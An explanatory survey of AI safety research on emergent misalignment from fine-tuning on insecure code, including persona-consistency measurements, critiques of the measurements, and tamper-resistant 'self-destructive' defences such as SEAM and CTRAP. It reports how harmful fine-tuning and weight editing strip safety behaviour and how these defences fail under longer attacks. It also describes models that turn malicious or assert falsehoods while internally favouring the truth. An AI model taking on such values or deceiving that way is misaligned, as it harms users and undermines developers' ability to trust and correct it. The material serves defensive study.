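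They tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. They fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code as a benign control. Each copy then played 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora, and answered a 30-question moral questionnaire in each role. The personas answered on a scale from 0 to 5, for example rating how far they agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority. The researchers asked every question ten times per persona, which gave about 30,000 answers from each copy. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a personality questionnaire.

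| GPT-4o | Original | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (0–100) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Coherence (0–100) | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Answers at either end of the scale, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Answers at either end of the scale, personality questionnaire | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Cases where a persona's ten answers to one moral question ranged over 4 points or more | 0 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 | 109 of 3,000 |

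Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme in all four model families. The KL divergence between the original and new answer distributions averaged 2.03 bits across families, compared with 0.57 bits after training on secure code.

Two further measures keep track of who gave which answer. Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average of persona $p$'s ten answers to question $q$, and let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of those answers. Costa and Vicente define

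$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{q}\,\bigl[\operatorname*{SD}_{p}(\mu_{pq})\bigr], \qquad R = \frac{1}{\operatorname*{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

Susceptibility, $S$, is large when different personas give different answers. Robustness, $R$, is large when each persona keeps giving the same answer to the same question.

Susceptibility ($S$) rose by 70% on average after training on insecure code, which means the personas differed more. However, $S$ can rise even when nuance is lost. In a hypothetical case, four personas average 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some question before training, and 0, 0, 5 and 5 after it. The standard deviation rises from 1.1 to 2.5, although the personas now hold two distinct opinions instead of four.

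Robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. The 15-point gap understates the difference because $R$ is a reciprocal. A 75% fall means that a persona's repeated answers vary about four times as much as before, while a 60% fall means two and a half times as much. Harmless training still caused a large part of the instability. When a persona's answers varied after training on secure code, they usually differed by a single point, but after training on insecure code they often differed by two or more.

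Some of the lost consistency may be a by-product of the more extreme answers. If a model answers 2 and 3 equally often, its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. If training makes all its answers extreme, the same even split may become one between 0 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

The effects were much smaller with other harmful data and gentler training settings. Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Susceptibility rose by 4% to 16%, and several increases were small compared with their standard errors. Robustness fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice. Datasets that made a model more misaligned tended to raise its susceptibility more, but there are only four data points per model for that comparison.

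A fifth family, DeepSeek-V3.1, did not fit the pattern. It answered most open questions with computer code after training on either secure or insecure code, so Costa and Vicente left it out of the main analysis. Its robustness fell by about 35% in both cases, which gives no sign of an extra loss from harmful training. Excluding it is reasonable, but Qwen3 was also in poor condition, with a coherence score of 51.2 after training on insecure code and 45.6 after secure code. GPT-4o gives the clearest evidence, since its ordinary answers stayed coherent after both kinds of training.

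### What the knowledge tests missed

None of the four families showed a detectable loss on MMLU after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 each scored about 2.3 points lower, a difference that chance could explain, and Qwen3.5 scored higher. But Costa and Vicente used only 228 questions, four from each subject, so a fall of 2.3 points amounts to about five questions. They asked each question ten times, which measured performance on those questions more reliably but did not broaden the sample, so a real loss of three or four points could have gone undetected.

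They also checked that GPT-4o could still follow the questionnaire's format. They gave it tables that matched letters with numbers from 0 to 5 and asked for the number next to a given letter. All three copies answered correctly 300 times out of 300, so the extreme ratings don't come from an inability to produce the numbers in between.

A model can thus do about as well on a knowledge test as before while its portrayals of people become cruder and less stable. The usual evidence that a change of values has left competence intact comes from MMLU and similar tests, which don't require a model to play a character. A developer who relied on them could miss a loss that matters for fiction, tutoring or rehearsing a difficult conversation.

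It is less certain that the portrayals lost accuracy. Nobody knows how a Himalayan tour guide would answer the questionnaire, and some people hold extreme moral views. The training may also have given the models a general tendency to choose the ends of any scale, much as steering led Kim and colleagues' models to rate everything about equally. Researchers could test for this by asking the fine-tuned models for ratings that involve no persona, such as how heavy a cat is on a scale from 0 to 5. The wide swings between attempts are harder to reconcile with an accurate portrayal, since a tour guide who strongly agrees that children should respect authority should not strongly disagree a moment later.

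Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models with the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 playing eight openly toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer. The toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated care and fairness highly and tended to rate loyalty, authority and purity highly as well. This counts against the idea that training simply selected one of those eight characters. However, a malicious character might lie about its morals, and uniformly high ratings could also come from a tendency to agree with any statement in the questionnaire.

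### Fewer directions inside the network

To look for a matching change inside a model, Costa and Vicente gave the three copies of Qwen3 short descriptions of 1,000 personas. They recorded each copy's activations at the end of each description, after each of the network's 94 layers. At each layer, every persona is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. They wanted to know how many directions the points spread out in.

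They measured this with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the points along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others, the ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

When three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If one of the three variances grows to four times its size, the ratio falls to $36/18 = 2$, because most of the variation lies along a single direction. Moving all the personas the same distance in the same direction, for instance toward malice, leaves the ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift in character cannot explain a fall in the ratio.

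In the final layer, the ratio for the copy trained on insecure code was 10.5% below the original's, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. The difference was small and uneven in most other layers, and averaged half a percentage point across all 94. The final layers may matter most for what the model writes because they are closest to its output, but the effect is far from a general collapse.

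The same worked example shows why the result is hard to interpret. When one variance grew fourfold, the other two did not change, and no distinction between personas disappeared. Training on insecure code may likewise have made one contrast, such as that between kind and cruel people, much more prominent without erasing the others. To find out whether the others were erased, one could check whether a simple classifier can still predict each persona's profession, age or politics from the activations.

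Costa and Vicente analysed one training run per condition. Their error ranges cover variation from the choice of personas but not variation between training runs. A difference of 7 points in one layer could fall within the normal variation between runs, and only further runs would show whether it does.

### Playing a person and predicting one

The ability to play many characters resembles the ability to model other agents, but they may not be the same. Costa and Vicente did not test whether their models became worse at predicting real people or at tracking story characters' beliefs, which theory-of-mind tests require.

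A model's ability to play a character may depend on the same information as its ability to predict real people. To answer as a tour guide, for example, the model has to work out what a tour guide would think, and it needs the same information to predict a real guide's behaviour. Damage to the representations that distinguish one kind of person from another would then impair both abilities.

But the damage could instead affect only how the model speaks for a character, and not its understanding of that character. A model trained to play a malicious assistant might show that assistant's habits in every other role and still know how guides and teachers differ. Most theory-of-mind stories also depend on who saw what, rather than on what sort of person each character is. A model that lost the distinction between a guide and a teacher could still work out that someone who was out of the room doesn't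 know the keys have moved.

Researchers could test this directly by asking the same models to predict, in the third person, how various groups of people answered a real survey, then comparing the predictions with the actual answers. If the predictions stayed accurate while the role-play became extreme, the loss would be in the models' ability to play a role. Costa and Vicente have designed a game called Mini-Mafia, which measures how well models deceive others and detect deception. Testing the copies trained on secure and insecure code with this game would show whether harmful training makes a model worse at handling opponents with plans of their own.

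Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers to some questions about fishing or the sea, but none to the ordinary versions of the same questions, and it was as accurate on TruthfulQA as the original model. This suggests that a model trained on some harmful data can still keep a harmful character separate from a harmless one, at least when most of the data is benign.

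### The case against emergent misalignment

Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as distinctive as it seems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the claims in much research on human-like misbehaviour in AI go beyond the evidence. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 expressions of unpopular but harmless taste in art, music and architecture, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. Training on 200 harmless examples that mentioned things like manure and stool samples gave a rate of 4.52%. Another group had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code, so a rate of a few per cent is little evidence that harmful content caused the misalignment.

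The training on unpopular tastes also damaged the model in other ways, since only 918 of its 1,200 answers were coherent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that forgetting might explain some reports of emergent misalignment. Unusual data may make a model lose some of its earlier safety training or general reasoning instead of teaching it a malicious character. They want researchers to test a wider range of abilities before ruling this out.

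Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the scoring method. Researchers usually have another language model, the judge, rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores under 30 for alignment and over 50 for coherence. For one model trained on legal data, the rate was 27% or 42% depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted. Averaging over the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible score removed this problem, but the rate still varied with the choice of judge. On identical answers from the model with unpopular tastes, it was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini.

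Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found another weakness in earlier studies by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and make the model resist becoming misaligned a second time. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also found that a sudden internal change, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. They conclude that earlier studies may overstate how robust the effect is, but they do not deny that it exists.

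A different judge or threshold would be unlikely to eliminate the largest effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' most misaligned model gave harmful answers more than 60% of the time, while models trained on correct answers stayed close to the original rate. In Costa and Vicente's tests, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code but was 93.6 after training on secure code. The evidence that knowledge survives does not depend on a judge, because MMLU has fixed answers.

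Limited forgetting could still explain the harmful behaviour. A steady MMLU score counts against a general loss of ability, but a model could have lost its safety training and little else. Whether the model acquired harmful values or lost good ones matters less for the question of how far values can change, because in both cases its behaviour has changed a great deal while its knowledge has stayed much the same.

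The criticisms are more serious for persona-model collapse, because harmless training already produced much of the effect. Secure code is also a fairly weak control, since it is ordinary as well as harmless. Gupta and colleagues' data on unpopular tastes would be a stricter control. If a model trained on it also gave extreme and unstable answers when playing a tour guide, the cause would probably be the strangeness of the data rather than a change toward harmful values.

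## Building models whose competence fails if their values are changed

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. Training a model toward harm can leave most of its knowledge intact, so a developer who publishes a safe model also gives people most of what they need to make a capable harmful one. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that lose their general competence if someone trains them toward harm. They call these models self-destructive.

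Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced a similar term for something milder, a model that resists learning one harmful task but stays useful for others. Using a very small language model and a set of professional biographies, they tried to stop an attacker from training the model to identify each person's gender. They repeatedly simulated the attacker's training and adjusted the model's starting weights so that the simulated attacker would do badly. Afterwards, an attacker who started from the prepared model did no better than one who started from random weights, but the model kept its general ability and could still identify people's professions.

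### Setting harmful and harmless training against each other

A later method, SEAM, does aim at general ability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, start from the slopes of two errors as the weights change. Let $g_a$ be the slope of the model's error on harmful examples, in which it complies with dangerous requests, and $g_b$ the slope of its error on ordinary instructions. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the error on ordinary instructions by approximately

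$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\, |g_a|\,|g_b| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the slopes. If the angle is below 90°, learning harmful answers also helps with ordinary ones. If it is above 90°, learning harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. For example, if the slopes are equally long and 120° apart, each unit of progress on the harmful examples adds about half a unit of error on ordinary instructions.

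SEAM widens this angle by training the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta \cos\theta$$

The unlearning term falls as the model's error on harmful examples rises, so minimizing it means an attacker must reduce that error from a higher starting point. The refusal term is the model's error in imitating refusals of the same requests, and it also keeps the model stable. Without the refusal term, competence fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack. Without the cosine term, attacks hardly reduced competence, so the opposed slopes seem to cause the self-destruction.

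Wang and colleagues used 500 training steps to prepare a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained it and an unprotected copy on 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the answers, from 0 to 100, and competence is average accuracy on four general tests, including MMLU. The results after harmful training are averages of 20 runs.

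| Learning rate of harmful training | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: competence | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful training | 5.0 | 51.6% | 5.0 | 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

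Scores of about 26% are close to chance. The model's answers are then strings of words like "to" and "the", which explains why the classifier finds nothing harmful in them. At lower learning rates, the model lost up to 11 points of competence while its harmfulness hardly rose, so its competence began to fail before its values had changed much.

The unprotected copy is an essential control because harmful training can also badly damage the competence of a model without the protection. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that one Qwen model lost about 41 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when the training settings were chosen to maximise harmfulness regardless of competence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the unprotected copy lost at most 2 points, so the protected copy's collapse came from the protection.

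The competence of four newer Qwen and Llama models also fell to between 23% and 26% at the highest learning rate. Preparing them had already lowered it by 0.8 to 6.3 points, with the largest loss in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The protection was also less complete. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its competence stays above 30%. By that standard, harmful training compromised two of the newer Llama models at one learning rate each, though their harmfulness was only 12.6 and 17.5, compared with more than 77 for the unprotected versions.

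Harmless fine-tuning did not trigger the collapse. After training on film reviews, news articles or school mathematics, the protected Llama-2 model scored within 1.5 points of the unprotected one. The formula predicts this, because training on ordinary examples directly lowers the error on them. When the slopes oppose each other, this training should also push the model away from harmful answers.

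The protection worked differently on mixed data, where the model resisted the change of values without losing its competence. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest harmless, the protected model's harmfulness rose only to 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the unprotected model, and its competence stayed at 50.8%.

### Rehearsing an attack

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) prepares a model by simulating a harmful update and training the updated model to break down. The researchers had found that methods that only remove harmful knowledge stopped working after about 400 steps of harmful training. They attributed this to the model's general ability to learn, so their method targets that ability.

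They define collapse as producing the same word $e$, such as "error", whatever came before. The collapse loss is

$$\ell_C(\theta) = -\operatorname{mean}\bigl[\ln p_\theta(e \mid \text{preceding text})\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the model's weights and the average covers ordinary dialogue. If the model gives "error" a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. If it gives "error" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. The full objective is to minimise

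$$\ell_A(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_C\bigl(\theta - s\, g_a(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell_A$ is the error on helpful answers and refusals, $s$ is the size of the simulated step, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the trap. At each training step, the procedure calculates the harmful slope $g_a$, computes the weights that one harmful update would produce, and measures how close a model with those weights would be to collapse. It then adjusts the real weights so that the real model behaves well while the simulated one outputs "error".

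Yi and colleagues tested three models. They fine-tuned each one on 500 harmful examples and, separately, on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful answers after harmful training, unprotected → CTRAP | Accuracy after mathematics training, unprotected → CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 65.5% → 11.3% | 50.7% → 53.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% → 30.7% | 10.9% → 10.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 36.7% → 1.6% | 60.5% → 57.5% |

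The protected models could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the others. But Yi and colleagues give no general test scores from before or after harmful training, so they do not show how much competence the models lost. Their clearest evidence of collapse is a few sample answers that begin normally and then repeat "error" to the end. They also treat a rise in the collapse loss during harmful training as a sign of collapse, although by their own formula the loss should have fallen.

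The trap's effectiveness depended on the step size used to simulate harmful training. After training on 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of answers were harmful with the chosen step size, 8.4% with a step half as large and 10.8% with one five times as large. Yi and colleagues suggest that a step of the wrong size does not simulate real harmful training properly.

### Whether the coupling survives long training

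An attacker who has the weights can keep training for as long as they can afford. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, including CTRAP, by training four protected models on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. At the highest learning rate, every protected version of Llama 3.1 ended almost exactly as harmful as the unprotected version.

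Their results for CTRAP on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, include the competence scores that Yi and colleagues left out. Before the attack, the protected model scored 57.4% and the unprotected one 66.4%, so the protection itself seems to have reduced competence substantially. At the highest learning rate, harmful training raised the protected model's harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered its competence to 50.1%. That loss of about 7 points might inconvenience an attacker, but the model did not collapse.

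Zloczower and colleagues argue that such defences protect a model only near its released weights or along a short simulated attack, and that nothing maintains the protection once training moves the model further away. This is plausible for CTRAP, which simulates only one step of an attack. But their test may have been somewhat unfair to CTRAP, which depends heavily on its settings. They chose the best settings for four of the defences but used the final version of CTRAP from its training run. They also ran each attack only once.

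They did not test SEAM, but the same argument could apply to it, because the angle between the slopes can change as the weights move. In Wang and colleagues' own long runs, however, more training led to collapse instead of a competent harmful model. At a very low learning rate, the protected model's competence was 45.5% after 2,500 steps, 39.2% after 12,500 and 25.7% after 50,000, and its harmfulness did not exceed 10 at any of these points. This is encouraging, but a group that did not design the method needs to confirm it.

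The damage was also hard to undo. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model on the same 10,000 ordinary examples 50 times, and its competence rose only from 24.5% to 25.5%. The model therefore seems to have lost its abilities rather than merely stopped showing them.

SEAM protects only against further training. Wang and colleagues report that editing the weights directly to suppress refusals succeeded on 98% of requests to the protected model and 99% to the unprotected one. Additional training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%.

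### Tying bad characters to incompetence in pretraining

SEAM and CTRAP modify a finished model. In a 2026 forum discussion of alignment pretraining, one participant proposed linking competence to values during pretraining instead. Pretraining could associate misaligned characters with incompetence so thoroughly that strengthening such a character would also make the model stupid.

This proposal is conjecture. Tice and colleagues showed that text about AI in pretraining can change how often a model chooses misaligned actions, but they did not try to link those choices to a lack of ability. Ordinary pretraining doesn't seem to create a strong link, since Su and colleagues' models became malicious with almost no change in their MMLU scores. To test the proposal, researchers could pretrain one model on stories in which misaligned AI systems are bad at mathematics and science, and another on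 stories in which well-behaved and misaligned systems are equally bad at them. If harmful fine-tuning then lowered the first model's scores much more than the second's, the association between misalignment and incompetence would be impairing the first model's abilities.

Another participant doubted that the link would hold. They argued that a model taught about stupid villains could still combine malice with the brilliance it had learned from other characters, and that later training on difficult problems might weaken the association. A model that plays an incompetent character may also still have the knowledge it fails to show, just as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models asserted falsehoods while internally favouring the truth. Its incompetence might then be much easier to reverse than SEAM's collapse.

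The proposal could also damage the model's ability to predict other agents. Real fraudsters are often clever, and a model that had learned to expect malicious agents to be foolish would underestimate them. Restricting the stories to AI characters might limit this problem, but the model would then have a false picture of misaligned AI systems and could be worse at helping people detect them.

### A limit that depends on a system's history

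Before harmful training, the protected and unprotected Llama-2 models were almost equally competent and equally harmless. The same harmful training then made the unprotected model harmful without reducing its competence, but left the protected model producing gibberish. The unprotected model shows that a network of this design can have harmful values and keep its original competence. The protected model's collapse therefore comes from the 500 earlier training steps that protected it, not from a conflict between harmful values and intelligence.

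How far training can change a system's values without impairing its competence depends partly on the system's earlier training, and not only on the nature of intelligence. If an ordinary model becomes less competent when its values change, its earlier training may have coupled the two by accident, and a model trained differently might lose no competence.

Deliberately coupling a model's competence to its values can remove the advantage of starting from an existing model, which matters a great deal if few people can afford to train a new one. It doesn't change which combinations of values and competence are possible in principle, because someone with enough data and computing power could always train a new model from scratch.

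### Correcting a protected model

Developers may later find that they gave a model the wrong values, and a safeguard that makes competence collapse when attackers change those values could also stop developers from correcting them. Wang and colleagues showed that at least some mild corrections are possible without a collapse. They trained the protected Llama-2 model to answer 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. In another test, it then refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones. Its competence score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%.

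That correction did not conflict with what the trap protects. Correction is harder if the developers misjudged what counts as harmful. Suppose they included answers about lethal drug doses among the harmful examples, and a hospital later wants the model to discuss those doses with its pharmacists. Training the model to do so might resemble an attack and ruin it. The trap can also be triggered by kinds of harm that were not among its examples. When Wang and colleagues prepared a model using only half of the 14 categories of harm in their dataset, it still collapsed after intensive training on the other half. This makes SEAM a better defence, but it also makes it harder to predict which corrections are safe.

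Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping a copy of the model from before the preparation, correcting that copy and then preparing it again, but people with only the released weights could not. As Henderson and colleagues point out, the model's creator decides which uses to block, and that judgement may be biased. SEAM's formula doesn't require the blocked values to be bad, so in principle a developer could use it to make a harmful model collapse when someone tries to improve it.
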